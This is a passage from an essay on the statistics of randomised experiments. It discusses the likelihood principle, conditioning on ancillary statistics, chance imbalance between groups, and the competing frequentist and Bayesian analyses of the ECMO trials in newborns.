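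A larger trial doesn't change this. In Basu's diet experiment, with its perfect record in 15 pairs, the sharp null hypothesis gives the complete data a probability of 1/2^15, as does every other table that agrees with the recorded weights. The tables differ in the probability they give to a perfect record of some kind. If the improved diet adds more weight than any two paired animals would otherwise differ by, every allocation produces a perfect record, so its probability is 1. A frequentist compares the tables by the probability of a perfect record, which leaves out which animals got which diet and exactly how much they gained. The likelihood principle requires comparing them by the probability of the complete data.

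A Bayesian therefore needs a prior or a model to learn anything about the missing outcomes. The figure of 2.7 came entirely from the normal model. If the treatment does nothing, the units would have yielded 5, 4, 3 and 2 without it. If it adds 1, they would have yielded 4, 4, 2 and 2. The second set of yields is 2.7 times as probable as the first for someone who expects yields close to 3. Someone with no expectations about untreated yields could not calculate this ratio.

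A perfect record in 15 pairs, or in 1,500, does not favour any table over the sharp null hypothesis. Frequentists may find this incredible, but anyone can write down a table that fits the data after seeing them. The claim that the diet works covers a great many tables, most of which do not fit, so a fair comparison has to give weights to all of them. The flat likelihood shows how heavily Bayesian inference depends on the prior here, though it does not refute Bayesian inference. It also undermines any suggestion that the likelihood principle lets us infer a treatment's effect from the data alone.

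A frequentist who holds the whole layout fixed is in a worse position, because her reference set again shrinks to one result and her significance level is 1. Basu describes a similar case, in which a number X is equally likely to be anywhere between θ and θ + 1. If X is 7.3, θ must be between 6.3 and 7.3, and every value in that range has the same likelihood. The fractional part of X, 0.3, is ancillary. But once we hold it fixed, each θ allows only one value of X, so no randomness remains from which to calculate an error probability. The data still narrow down θ when the reference set contains only one result, but the frequentist has no way to use them.

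### Birnbaum's retreat and Mayo's challenge

Birnbaum, who published the first proof in 1962, later rejected its conclusion. Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, quotes his complaint that likelihood gives no useful control over the probability of misinterpreting data. He blamed his own formulation of conditionality for leading him to "the monster of the likelihood axiom". He eventually found the principle clearly plausible only when θ has two possible values, both named in advance.

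The four-unit trial shows why that case is different. Suppose the scientists know that one of the first two tables above must be true, so that the treatment either does nothing or adds 1 to these particular yields. Under TCTC, both tables produce 5, 4, 3 and 2. Under any of the other five layouts, the tables would have differed in at least one yield, and the trial would have settled the question. A would be foolish to average over those five layouts when she knows she drew the only useless one. But experimenters can't normally reduce the possibilities to two tables, so Birnbaum's retreat would leave them free to use error probabilities in practice. He had changed his mind because he wanted to control errors, which wouldn't persuade someone like Lindley, who denies that this is what evidence means.

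Many frequentists reject the likelihood principle because of a different example, which Mayo also discusses. A researcher keeps taking measurements until their mean is 1.96 standard errors above zero, which happens after 169 measurements. Another planned from the start to take 169 and gets the same mean. Their likelihoods are proportional, so under the likelihood principle their evidence is the same. Yet the first researcher was certain to get such a result eventually, even if the true mean is zero. This is a serious reason to care about how the data arose, but it applies less clearly to A and B, since neither let the yields influence what they did next.

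Mayo, a philosopher of science, argues that Birnbaum's proof fails even for those who accept conditionality. She takes conditionality to mean that once we know which experiment produced the data, we should use that experiment's error probabilities and not an average over both experiments. The proof first treats the two results as equivalent within the combined experiment, where the average applies, and then uses conditionality to return to the separate experiments. She objects that nobody can use both the average and the separate experiment's error probabilities for the same result, unless the two happen to agree.

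The two scientists illustrate her point. In the combined experiment that selects A's procedure with probability 3/5, the chance of a difference of 2 or more under the null hypothesis is 3/5 × 1/3 + 2/5 × 1/4 = 0.30. A statistician who does not know which procedure was used would report 0.30 in either case. Once he knows, conditionality requires him to report 0.33 for A or 0.25 for B, but he never has grounds for saying that these two values are the same.

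Commentators disagreed about this argument. One *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014) accuses Mayo of attacking a straw man, because Birnbaum's principle is a claim that two pieces of evidence are equivalent, whereas hers is an instruction to prefer one calculation to another. Another *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014) accepts her reasoning but denies that it completely disposes of the theorem.

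Both replies are compatible with a modest version of her claim. Lindley's conditionality principle is an equation, and anyone who accepts it in that form must accept the conclusion. A frequentist can instead adopt the instruction and condition on the coin toss that selected 5 trials or 100, without giving up error probabilities.

But this does not rescue the randomisation test. Birnbaum's combined experiment is imaginary, whereas A actually drew one layout out of six. If each layout counts as a separate experiment, then under Mayo's own instruction A should use only TCTC, which leaves her with a reference set of one. A frequentist who wants to keep the test has to explain why a layout is not an experiment in this sense. One explanation is that when a coin selects one of two measuring instruments, one may be far more precise than the other (in Mayo's version, their variances differ by a factor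 of a million), whereas no layout has any such advantage over another, as far as A knows. This is Hinkley's idea of comparable cases again, and it defends the test better than pointing to a flaw in the proof does.

### More than one ancillary statistic

An experiment can have several ancillary statistics, as Basu's loaded die showed, and Lindley considered this a further embarrassment for frequentists who condition. Evans and Frangakis (2022), in *On Resolving Problems with Conditionality and Its Implications for Characterizing Statistical Evidence*, give an example with four possible results and two hypotheses.

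| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 | Result 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under θ1 | 2/12 | 2/12 | 4/12 | 4/12 |
| Probability under θ2 | 1/12 | 3/12 | 5/12 | 3/12 |

Suppose the experimenter observes result 1 and chooses θ1, because result 1 is more probable under θ1 than under θ2. She wants to know how often this method picks θ1 when θ2 is true. The event "1 or 2" has probability 1/3 under both hypotheses, so it is ancillary, and if she conditions on it, the error probability is 1/4. But "1 or 3" is also ancillary, with probability 1/2 under both, and conditioning on it gives an error probability of 1/6.

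Evans and Frangakis suggest a way to choose. We condition on an ancillary statistic because its probabilities do not matter, so changing them should affect nothing else. Suppose we raise the probability of "1 or 2" from 1/3 to 1/2 and keep the proportions within each group the same. The probability of "1 or 3" is then 1/2 under θ1 but 7/16 under θ2, so that event has become informative. They call an ancillary statistic stable if changing its probabilities can never make another ancillary statistic informative, and they would condition only on stable ones. A single most detailed stable statistic always exists, so the ambiguity disappears, and Birnbaum's theorem does not follow from the revised principle. They admit that this statistic is often trivial, in which case there is nothing to condition on.

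Their criterion allows A's test, but the justification is fragile. Consider the event that she either draws TTCC and finds that unit 1 yields more than 3, or draws TCTC and finds that unit 1 yields 3 or less. Unit 1 gets the treatment in both layouts, so its yield is the same in both. If that yield is above 3, the event happens when she draws TTCC; otherwise, it happens when she draws TCTC. Its probability is 1/6 either way, so it is ancillary. But if TTCC were more probable than TCTC, the probability of the event would depend on the yield of unit 1, and the event would be informative. The layout is therefore not stable, and A doesn't have to condition on it.

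This depends on the layouts having equal probabilities. Suppose A's six probabilities differed very slightly, so that no two sets of layouts had the same total probability. Then no event of this kind would be ancillary, the layout would be stable, and she would have to hold it fixed and lose her test. A tiny bias in the draw can hardly make so much difference to what her yields show. The revised principle removes an ambiguity, but it doesn't give a convincing reason to treat random allocation differently from other ancillary statistics.

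### Relaxing the principle

A frequentist can also accept that the conditionality principle conflicts with the randomisation test, and give up part of the principle. Vovk, who regards the loss of the test as a failure of the principle, supports this with an example about prediction. A researcher has a large number n of pairs (x, y), in which all the values of x are different and y always equals x. She must predict y for a new x. If all the pairs, including the new one, are independent draws from the same unknown distribution, she can predict that y will equal x, with an error probability of at most 1/(n + 1). But if she holds all the values of x fixed and assumes nothing about how y depends on x, she can say nothing about the new y, because its distribution could be anything.

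The example resembles the problem of the missing outcomes. In both, the random draw is the only connection the frequentist has assumed between what she has seen and what she hasn't, and full conditioning removes it. A Bayesian makes the connection with a prior. Vovk recommends approximate conditioning as one aim among several.

His argument assumes that we are more confident that the randomisation test is sound than that conditioning is right. It would not have persuaded Basu, who gave up the test rather than conditioning. Still, Lindley could not fairly present the likelihood principle as having no drawbacks, because under it every table of potential outcomes that fits the data has the same likelihood.

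Approximate conditioning would also let A and B agree. If A decides that TCTC is comparable only with the other layouts that do not put both treated units at one end, her reference set is the same as B's, and her level falls from 33 to 25 per cent. But to justify this, she has to share B's view that the units' position matters, and she cannot learn from the draw whether it does.

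## A trial with two patients: whether the probability applies once the allocation is known

A two-patient trial described by Greenland (1990), an epidemiologist, shows more directly than Lindley's four-unit example what random allocation does not achieve. Greenland asks whether giving lidocaine as a precaution prevents death within 72 hours of admission to hospital for a heart attack. He enrols two successive emergency admissions and tosses a fair coin. Only the first patient gets lidocaine if it lands heads, and only the second if it lands tails.

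Suppose that lidocaine does nothing, and that the first patient was going to survive and the second was going to die.

| Toss | Patient on lidocaine | Other patient | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | First, survives | Second, dies | Lidocaine saved a life |
| Tails | Second, dies | First, survives | Lidocaine cost a life |

The two apparent effects average zero, which is the true effect, so the estimate is unbiased in Neyman's sense. But it is off by one life whichever way the coin lands. Epidemiologists call this confounding, meaning that the treatment's effect is mixed up with the effects of nuisance factors. *Randomization does not help much, comparability does* quotes Greenland's conclusion that the study will be "completely confounded" whatever the outcome of the toss. Greenland adds that an experimenter can make severe confounding as improbable as she likes by enrolling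 more patients.

A frequentist who announces effects only at the 5 per cent level can accept all of this, because she will never announce one from this trial. If the patient on lidocaine survives and the other dies, the significance level is 1/2, the lowest that a single toss allows. Her probability of a false announcement is therefore zero.

A single patient can be informative when there is outside information. Baetu's *Causal Inference in Biomedical Research* considers a disease that kills everyone who has it. If a treated patient recovers, it is reasonable to credit the treatment, because nothing else has ever led to a recovery. If 80 per cent of patients recover anyway, one recovery shows almost nothing, and even 20 recoveries out of 20 would occur about 1 per cent of the time if the treatment had no effect. In the fatal disease, the evidence comes from knowing how little the outcome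 varies without treatment, and allocating the treatment by coin toss would not add to it.

The frequentist gets her evidence by repeating the toss. Suppose Greenland ran his trial on five pairs of patients, and each time the patient on lidocaine survived and the other died. Each of the five comparisons is still completely confounded. But if the drug does nothing, the coin must have assigned lidocaine to the survivor five times in a row, which has a probability of 1/32, or about 3 per cent. She doesn't have to remove the confounding from any pair, because she only needs to know the chance that it favours the drug in all five.

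### A fair draw that treats every stronger animal

That chance describes the tosses before they are made. Lane's comment on Basu's diet experiment, in DasGupta's collection, includes a case in which the scientist can see the resulting allocation. In each of the 15 pairs, he can tell which animal has more growth potential. His random number generator works properly, yet it assigns the improved diet to the animal with more potential in every pair, and all 15 of these animals end up heavier than their partners.

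The significance level is 1/32,768, the same as when the scientist could not tell the animals apart. Lane suggests that the design may have been flawed and the experiment scientifically quite uninformative, but he points out that nothing in Fisher's reasoning changes the calculation.

The level is correct as an error probability. Suppose that, on equivalent diets, the stronger animal in each pair, meaning the one with more growth potential, always gains more. A useless diet then produces a perfect record only if the draw treats the stronger animal in all 15 pairs, which has probability 1/32,768. So the level is the chance of an accident that the scientist can see has happened, and the accident's rarity is no longer a reason to discount it. If the stronger animal has only a 90 per cent chance of gaining more, independently in each pair, a useless diet would produce a perfect record under this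 draw about 21 per cent of the time.

On Lane's interpretation, the figure of 1/32,768 does not apply, because the scientist never regarded the animals in a pair as interchangeable. Lane would have grouped the pairs beforehand by what the scientist expected of them, and used random draws to check those expectations. He accepts that the resulting analysis would be less likely to win general agreement.

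The scientist could have drawn only from balanced allocations, as in Basu's dialogue, which would have ruled out treating all 15 stronger animals by chance. Seven or eight of the stronger animals are treated in 12,870 allocations, so a perfect record would have had a level of 1/12,870. Frequentists can also compare a result only with similarly unbalanced draws, but only one draw treats all 15 stronger animals, so the level would be 1.

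### From a chance to a belief

The step that fails in Lane's example is direct inference, which here goes from the chance of such a draw to a belief about this particular draw. The step is hard to object to in ordinary cases. The philosopher Henry Kyburg imagines a die that we know lands on five in 20 to 30 per cent of rolls. We should then stake no more than two dollars to win eight on a five, unless we know something more about that roll.

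Philosophers disagree about how to handle the "something more". Isaac Levi's rule in *Kyburg on Random Designators* is to use the chance for the most specific description we know to be true of the trial. If we know that Levi tossed a coin at a certain time in room 728 of Philosophy Hall, the relevant chance is that of heads on a toss by Levi at that time in that room. Usually we also believe that the room and the person make no difference, so the chance is still 1/2. The rule is a version of Rudolf Carnap's requirement of total evidence, that beliefs should rest on everything one knows.

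In Greenland's trial, both sides agree that before the toss there is a chance of 1/2 that lidocaine will go to the patient with the better prospects. Suppose that the first patient is much younger, and that a reader is 90 per cent sure that he has the better prospects. The coin lands heads, and he gets the lidocaine. By Bayes' rule, her belief that it went to the patient with the better prospects is now

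(1/2 × 0.9) / (1/2) = 0.9

Tails would have lowered it to 0.1. Frequencies give the same answer. In 200 trials with patients like these, the coin lands heads about 100 times, and in 90 of those trials the drug goes to the patient with the better prospects. The coin lands tails about 100 times, and the patient with the better prospects gets the drug in 10 of those trials. The total is 100 out of 200, as expected with a fair coin, but someone who knows that the coin landed heads should expect 90 out of 100.

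If the reader knew only that one patient arrived before the other, her belief could well stay at 1/2 after the toss. She would then hold it because she had no reason to favour either patient, and it would no longer depend on whether the coin was fair.

Levi and Kyburg differ on a reader who learns something whose relevance she doesn't know, such as the patients' bed numbers. Under Levi's rule, she needs to know the chance for a trial in which the patient in bed 12 gets the drug. She doesn't know it unless she can judge the bed number irrelevant, and without it, knowing that the coin was fair no longer determines her degree of belief. Under Kyburg's rule, she uses the broader frequency until more specific statistics conflict with it. There are no such statistics for bed numbers, so she keeps 1/2, whereas survival rates by age would replace it. Kyburg's approach keeps more of the frequentist's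 probabilities usable after the draw, but it depends on which statistics exist. Neither approach lets Lane's scientist keep 1/32,768 if he has good records of how animals with more growth potential do.

*Randomization does not help much, comparability does* quotes a conclusion that Joseph Kadane and Teddy Seidenfeld reached in 1990. A reader of a trial has to judge that the allocation is irrelevant to the outcomes the units would have shown anyway. Kadane and Seidenfeld found nothing about randomising that makes this judgement compelling, and they suspected that people who hold it have other grounds.

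This is right about the judgement that the two groups are alike, which is about the patients. But it understates how the coin helps a reader who has never seen them. If a doctor had chosen who got lidocaine, and the reader thought that doctors give it to the healthier patient four times out of five, she would put the probability that it went to the patient with the better prospects at 0.8. If a coin decided, she learns nothing about either patient's health from knowing who got the drug.

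In *Randomization and Uncertain Inference*, Kyburg and Teng (2002) give randomisation at most a small role from a Bayesian point of view, but a central role in controlling long-run error rates. These assessments are compatible because a stated error rate can be exactly right and still be the wrong guide to a particular case.

### Evidence or input

Levi thought that the frequentist's direct inference was legitimate if she made it early enough. He distinguished using data as evidence from using them as input. Someone who uses data as evidence adds them to everything else she knows and then decides what to conclude. To use them as input, she adopts a routine beforehand that assigns a conclusion to every possible result, and then follows it, much as a factory rejects every batch with more than three faulty parts.

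A person who uses data as input has to evaluate the routine before the draw. At that point, her most specific description of the draw is that it is fair, so she should use the known chances. In *Direct Inference and Randomization* (1983), Levi traces Fisher's rationale for randomising to the need to control systematic error, and a fair draw does this for anyone choosing a routine. A person who uses the data as evidence decides after the draw. By then, she knows which units received the treatment, and under Levi's rule she may not ignore that information.

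This distinction explains why each side finds its own position obvious. A drug regulator handling hundreds of applications has good reason to adopt a fixed routine and can defend it by its error rate. If the regulator also approved diets, it would approve the one Lane's scientist tested, and the error rate would already have allowed for such accidents. But the scientist wants to know whether his diet works, and he would be foolish to believe that it does because of this trial. Most readers of a published trial are in his position, because they did not commit to a routine before the draw and they learn the allocation and the results together.

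A routine can also include instructions for bad draws, such as ignoring any trial in which 13 or more of the stronger animals get the improved diet. The routine's error rate can still be calculated. Such instructions help only with nuisance factors that someone has thought of in advance.

### The capacity to mislead

Frequentists who want to use data as evidence need another answer, and Mayo's is the most developed. She argues that error probabilities matter even to people who don't care about long runs. Mayo (2018), in *Tour III Auditing*, illustrates this with Dr Hack, the fictional head of a drug company. His drug shows no significant benefit on any of the ten outcomes the company named in advance. He has his analyst search the data until a subgroup turns up in which the drug seems to help, and he reports only that result.

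To show the problem, Mayo quotes a calculation by the sociologist Hanan Selvin. If a researcher makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level and nothing has any effect, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. Dr Hack's method was very likely to find a benefit whether or not there was one, so it failed to test the drug on this occasion. His critics can say this without imagining him repeating his search for years. For Mayo, data support a claim only if they come from a severe test, one that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. On this view, an error probability matters because it measures a test's ability to expose a false claim.

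In the two-patient trial, a rule that credits lidocaine whenever only the treated patient survives has little capacity to expose a useless drug. If the drug is useless and one patient is going to live and the other to die, the rule has a one-half chance of wrongly crediting the drug. With 15 pairs and a separate toss for each, a useless diet would almost certainly fail to produce a perfect record, so the claim that the diet works has passed a serious test. Both conclusions are about these particular trials and would hold even if nobody ever ran another.

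Dr Hack's case is not quite like a random allocation. He measured ten outcomes and withheld at least nine, so part of the scandal is that he hid data a Bayesian would also want to see. An allocation that nobody drew has produced no data to hide. Basu could therefore condemn Dr Hack and still reject the randomisation test.

Lane's example is harder for Mayo than for Levi's regulator, because she wants to judge the particular case. A trial in which every stronger animal gets the improved diet has a large capacity to mislead, however improbable that allocation was. Mayo's account allows her to say this, because she treats error control as necessary but not sufficient for a severe test and expects an auditor to look for obstacles to moving from a statistical result to a causal claim. An auditor who noticed the growth potentials would reject the scientist's conclusion. But then the figure of 1/32,768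 does not measure how severely the trial tested the diet, and the auditor has to rely on a judgement about the animals, much as Lane does.

### How often chance unbalances the groups

Lane's draw is extremely improbable, but critics of randomisation argue that milder imbalances are common. The philosopher John Worrall wrote in 2002 that even if each factor has a small probability of being unbalanced, the probability that at least one is unbalanced may be high, because there are indefinitely many factors.

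*Randomization does not help much, comparability does* calculates how much two randomized groups can differ by chance. Suppose that each patient has a trait with probability p, independently of the others, and that random allocation puts n patients in each group. The number with the trait in each group has variance np(1 − p), and the two numbers are independent, so their difference has variance 2np(1 − p). With 20 patients per group and p = 1/2, the variance is 10 and the standard deviation is about 3.2 patients. The numbers with the trait will differ by five or more about 15 per cent of the time. With ten independent traits of this kind, the probability that the groups differ by that much on at least one is 81 per cent.

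Balance improves only slowly as the groups get larger. According to the paper, it takes 900 patients, 450 per group, before a difference of a tenth of the group's size is three standard deviations from zero. The paper also shows that groups balanced on each factor separately can still be imbalanced on a combination of factors. If an old man and a young woman get the treatment while an old woman and a young man do not, age and sex are both balanced, but the only person who might be pregnant is in the treated group.

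Senn, in *Randomization, ratios and rationality*, replies to Worrall that the number of factors doesn't matter, because they matter only through their effect on the outcome, which is a single variable. The experimenter cannot observe how much the outcome would have differed between the groups without the treatment, but she can observe how much it varies within them, and her test divides the difference between the groups by an estimate of error based on that variation. An unrecorded factor that could make the groups' outcomes differ will usually also make outcomes vary more within each group, so it increases the denominator of the ratio as well as the numerator.

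In a hypothetical trial of 40 patients, exactly 20 have an unrecorded trait that raises their score by 10 points. Nothing else, including the treatment, affects the scores. Random allocation puts 20 patients in each group.

| Patients with the trait (larger and smaller number) | Difference between group means | Standard error | Ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0 | 1.62 | 0 | 24.8% |
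| 11 and 9 | 1 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 40.9% |
| 12 and 8 | 2 | 1.59 | 1.26 | 23.0% |
| 13 and 7 | 3 | 1.55 | 1.94 | 8.7% |
| 14 and 6 | 4 | 1.49 | 2.69 | 2.2% |
| 15 and 5, or further apart | 5 or more | 1.40 or less | 3.56 or more | 0.4% |

In a t-test, the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level when the ratio is above 2.02. That happens only in the last two rows, which together have a probability of 2.6 per cent. The groups are unbalanced in three draws out of four, but the imbalance seldom produces a false positive. This does not depend on how many points the trait is worth. If it were worth 100 points instead of 10, the differences and the standard errors would all be ten times as large, so the ratios would be the same.

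Senn gives a more realistic version with 300 asthma patients, whose outcome is the volume of air they can breathe out in one second. Each patient's volume can depend on 30,000 genetic factors in any way. Once the volumes are fixed, he allocates the patients at random and calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of a treatment that does nothing. The genetic factors do not affect the probability that the interval contains zero. Senn quotes a letter in which Fisher makes the same point about field trials. Fisher writes, "Let the Devil choose the yields of the plots to his liking", and says the test is still valid if the experimenter then assigns the treatments at random.

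This refutes Worrall's argument as an objection to the error probability. Neither the number of possible nuisance factors nor the near certainty that some of them are unbalanced affects that probability. According to Senn, the usual calculation would be wrong if the experimenter knew that the important factors were perfectly balanced. In the top row of the table, as in "Student's" balanced layouts, the result is exact but the standard error is overcautious.

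### Balance and validity

Martinez and Teira (2022), in *Why Experimental Balance is Still a Reason to Randomize*, trace the dispute to different ideas of balance. Worrall means what they call Millean balance, after John Stuart Mill, in which every other cause has the same value in both groups. They agree with him that randomising does not guarantee this. But Fisher's method does not require it, because he measured the combined influence of the uncontrolled causes from the variation in the results.

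They take an example from Senn. In one trial, 71 patients each received both treatments in turn, which balanced their genes and much else, and the 95 per cent interval for the effect ran from 0.10 to 0.23. Another trial compared the same treatments on separate groups of patients, and its interval ran from 0.02 to 0.74. The second interval is more than five times as wide, but having 74 observations rather than 142 would by itself account for a factor of only about 1.4. Most of the first trial's gain in precision therefore came from comparing patients with themselves. Both intervals are valid, and the less balanced trial has the wider one.

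Maziarz (2024), in *Randomized experiments and causal inference*, thinks that Martinez and Teira concede too much to Worrall. He argues that randomising does balance the groups "in the statistical sense". On his view, only the total influence of all the factors has to balance. The most likely division makes that total equal in the groups, and large departures from equality have a low probability that can be calculated. He compares this with tossing a fair coin four times, which gives exactly two heads in only 6 of the 16 possible sequences, though nobody takes the other ten as a sign that the coin is unfair.

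The table fits his description, since 10 and 10 is the most probable single split, but Greenland's trial does not. If its two patients have different prospects, neither allocation is balanced, so even the most likely division cannot make the influences equal. In larger trials too, "balance in the statistical sense" is a property of the procedure, and an individual trial, which is what Worrall asked about, may still be unbalanced.

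Maziarz and Senn have shown that the error statement is valid without balance, but balance still matters to someone interpreting the result. Suppose the draw in the invented trial puts 14 patients with the trait in the treated group and 6 in the other. The test falsely indicates an effect. A reader who knows nothing about the trait cannot tell that the result is wrong, and can say only that such errors are rare. With a record of the trait, a reader can compare treated and untreated patients who share it and will find no difference.

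Senn would make that comparison too. He adjusts for any recorded factor that predicts the outcome, whether or not it is balanced, and dislikes preliminary tests for imbalance. Others go further and discard a bad draw, as Fisher thought he would if he drew a Knut Vik square. *Randomization does not help much, comparability does* considers this inconsistent, because an experimenter who rejects bad-looking draws without a stated rule no longer knows the distribution that was supposed to justify the test. A rule fixed in advance would answer that objection, but it would not explain why a frequentist should want to redraw if only the error probability mattered.

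The same paper overstates when it claims that an imbalance in a recorded trait is a sign of imbalances in unrecorded ones. In its model the traits are independent, so an imbalance in one is no evidence of imbalance in the others. If the traits are related, adjusting for the recorded one removes part of the imbalance in the others.

Lane's scientist cannot adjust for growth potential, because every animal with more of it got the improved diet and every animal with less got the standard one. He therefore cannot compare the diets within either kind, and his 15 pairs are as completely confounded as Greenland's two patients. Martinez and Teira describe Fisher's remedy for a doubtful result, which was to repeat the experiment and see whether the effect persists. A new draw would almost certainly put animals of both kinds on each diet, but it would be a new experiment. A colleague who didn't know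 about the growth potentials would report strong evidence from the original experiment, at a level of 1/32,768, but the scientist should not, even though he has the same weights and the same fair draw.

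## The ECMO trial: which allocations belong in the comparison

Lane's scientist has good reason to reject the reference set that his colleague uses. The choice of reference set also mattered in a real trial, published in 1985. Eleven newborns received a new treatment and lived, and one received standard care and died. Statisticians have calculated significance levels for this result ranging from 0.001 to 0.62.

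The babies had persistent pulmonary hypertension, a condition in which too little blood flows through the lungs to pick up oxygen. The new treatment was ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation), a simplified heart-lung machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. According to Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, about 80 per cent of severe cases had died under standard care for many years, while several centres reported that at least 80 per cent survived with ECMO. None of those centres had a control group. Robert Bartlett and his colleagues at the University of Michigan wanted one, but they did not want to keep assigning half the babies to a treatment that was doing worse. They therefore let the results change the chances of assignment:

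1. Put one ball for ECMO and one for standard care in an urn.
2. For each new infant, draw a ball at random, give the treatment it stands for, and put the ball back.
3. If the infant lives, add a ball for the same treatment. If the infant dies, add a ball for the other treatment.

| Infant | ECMO balls | Standard-care balls | Chance of ECMO | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | ECMO, lived |
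| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | Standard care, died |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3/4 | ECMO, lived |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4/5 | ECMO, lived |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 10/11 | ECMO, lived |

The urn assigned ten infants, nine of them to ECMO. Two more received ECMO after the trial had reached its planned size, and both lived. Including them gives the usual count of 11 infants on ECMO and 1 on conventional treatment.

The Michigan team had planned the trial to choose between two treatments. They calculated that with ten infants they would pick the better treatment at least 95 per cent of the time if the survival rates differed by 40 percentage points or more. In Levi's terms, they were using the data as input to a routine. Readers who wanted to use the data as evidence had the result for only one infant on standard care.

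### Five levels for one result

The simplest analysis treats the group sizes as fixed at 11 and 1. If ECMO makes no difference, the one infant who died would have died under either treatment, and the chance that this infant was the one of the 12 on standard care is 1/12, or 0.083. This is Fisher's exact test, the same calculation as for the cups of tea. Begg (1990), in *On Inferences from Wei's Biased Coin Design for Clinical Trials*, lists this result alongside four other significance levels. Two of them come from L. J. Wei, who helped devise the urn rule and analysed the trial in 1988. The last column of the table applies the same reasoning to only the ten infants whom the urn assigned.

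| Reference set | 12 infants | 10 infants |
|---|---|---|
| A fair coin toss for each infant (Wei) | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| All the draws the urn could have produced (Wei) | 0.051 | 0.064 |
| Draws with one infant on standard care, all equally probable | 0.083 | 0.10 |
| Draws with one infant on standard care, with the urn's probabilities and a death that could have fallen on any infant | 0.28 | 0.30 |
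| The same, but with the order of deaths and survivals fixed | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Wei's 0.051 uses the urn's real probabilities. If ECMO makes no difference, the second infant would have died and the other 11 would have lived whichever treatment they were given. Only two sequences of draws put all 11 survivors on ECMO. One is the actual sequence, with probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × … × 12/13 = 1/26. The other gives ECMO to all 12 infants. Its probability is 1/78, because the second infant's death on ECMO would have added a ball for standard care and made the later run of ECMO less likely. The sum is 4/78, or 0.051. Wei's 0.001 comes from ignoring the urn. It matches the probability under fair coin tosses, where 4 of the 4,096 equally likely patterns give all 11 survivors the same treatment.

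For the level of 0.62, the analyst considers only the 12 draws that put exactly one infant on standard care. The urn gives these draws very unequal probabilities, 66/1,716 if that infant is the second, 1/1,716 if it is the first, and 4/1,716 for each of the other ten. The draw that puts the second infant on standard care therefore has 66/107 of the total probability, or 0.62. The 0.28 is calculated from the same urn, but by averaging over which infant died, assuming each was equally likely to die.

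The level of 1/12 is hard to defend, because calculating it treats 12 draws as equally probable when their probabilities were very different. In Zhang and Zhao's terms, the test that produces it is a quasi-randomisation test. The calculations that give 0.051 and 0.62 both use the real probabilities, and a frequentist could adopt either procedure in advance and keep her guarantee on error.

The argument for 0.051 is that the group sizes are not ancillary in this trial. If ECMO saves every infant and standard care saves none, the urn produces a split of 11 to 1 in favour of ECMO 24 per cent of the time. If the treatments are equivalent and only the second infant was going to die, the urn produces that split 6 per cent of the time. The split is therefore evidence about ECMO, much as the number of trials became informative in Basu's altered example. An analyst who holds the split fixed discards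 that evidence.

But 0.051 also depends on how many balls the urn contained at the start. Lin and Wei (1989), in a *Comment* on Ware's paper, mention that the Michigan team later thought it might have been better to start with three balls of each kind. The same treatments and outcomes for the same 12 infants would then have given a level of 0.015. Lindley's difficulty with the two scientists therefore also arises in a real trial.

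### The Bayesian analysis of the ten infants

A Bayesian analysis need not model the urn, because the chance of each assignment depended only on results that the team had already recorded. The probability of the whole sequence of assignments, 1/22 for the ten infants, therefore cancels in Bayes' rule. Assignment of this kind is called ignorable. Ignorability requires a record of everything that went into the decision about the next patient, as Berchialla, Gregori and Baldi point out in *The Role of Randomization in Bayesian and Frequentist Design of Clinical Trial*.

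Royall (1989), in his *Comment* on the same paper, analysed the ten infants with two priors that Ware had used for a later trial. The first prior gives probability 1/3 to each of three possibilities: ECMO is worse than standard care, equally good, or better. Within each possibility, it spreads probability evenly over the survival rates allowed. Averaged over those rates, the probability of nine survivals on ECMO and one death on standard care is 1/1,100 if ECMO is worse, 1/110 if the treatments are equal, and 1/11 if ECMO is better. The probabilities of the three possibilities given these results are therefore in the ratio 1 : 10 : 100, so the probability that ECMO is better is 100/111, or 90 per cent. The second prior adds the record of 13 earlier infants at two Boston hospitals, of whom 2 had survived standard care, and raises the probability to 99.96 per cent.

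The Bayesian answer doesn't depend on the number of balls in the urn, but the difference between 90 and 99.96 per cent comes entirely from the weight given to the 13 earlier infants. Begg (1989), in another *Comment*, rejected both priors. He saw no sense in giving exact equality a probability of a third, and he thought that anyone who trusted the old records as much as randomised data would have had no reason to run a trial.

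### The Boston trial

The Michigan result had not convinced Ware and his colleagues in Boston, mainly because there was only one control. In 1986 they began their own trial. They assigned infants at random in blocks of four until one treatment had four deaths, and then gave every new infant the other treatment. The fourth death on standard care came with the 19th infant. By then, 6 of 10 infants had survived with standard care and all 9 had survived with ECMO. The next 20 infants all received ECMO, and 19 survived.

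For the 19 randomised infants, Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.054. Begg preferred the two-sided p-value, 0.09, and noted that it would have been 0.21 if one more infant had survived on standard care.

Kass and Greenhouse (1989) analysed the same 19 infants with 84 different priors. They measured the effect by the odds ratio, the odds of survival with ECMO divided by the odds with standard care. They wanted priors that suited a cautious sceptic who could have accepted the trial as ethical. Their preferred prior treats benefit and harm as equally likely and gives a probability of 1/2 to an odds ratio between 1/3 and 3. They also used data on the 13 earlier infants, but at reduced weight, because full weight would imply that the trial had needed no control group.

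With this prior, the probability that ECMO is better rises from 50 to about 95 per cent, and the probability that it improves the odds by at least half is about 90 per cent. A more pessimistic sceptic who began 75 per cent sure that ECMO was worse would end at least 67 per cent sure that it was better. Kass and Greenhouse called the evidence "by no means overwhelming" but probably sufficient to stop randomising. They found that a test of exact equality was much more sensitive to the prior, with the evidence ranging from 15.7 to 1 against equality to 2.1 to 1 in favour of it among the priors they list.

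Ware's calculations had led him to a similar conclusion about stopping. Royall replied that the same calculations, applied to the Michigan infants, implied that the Boston trial should never have started.

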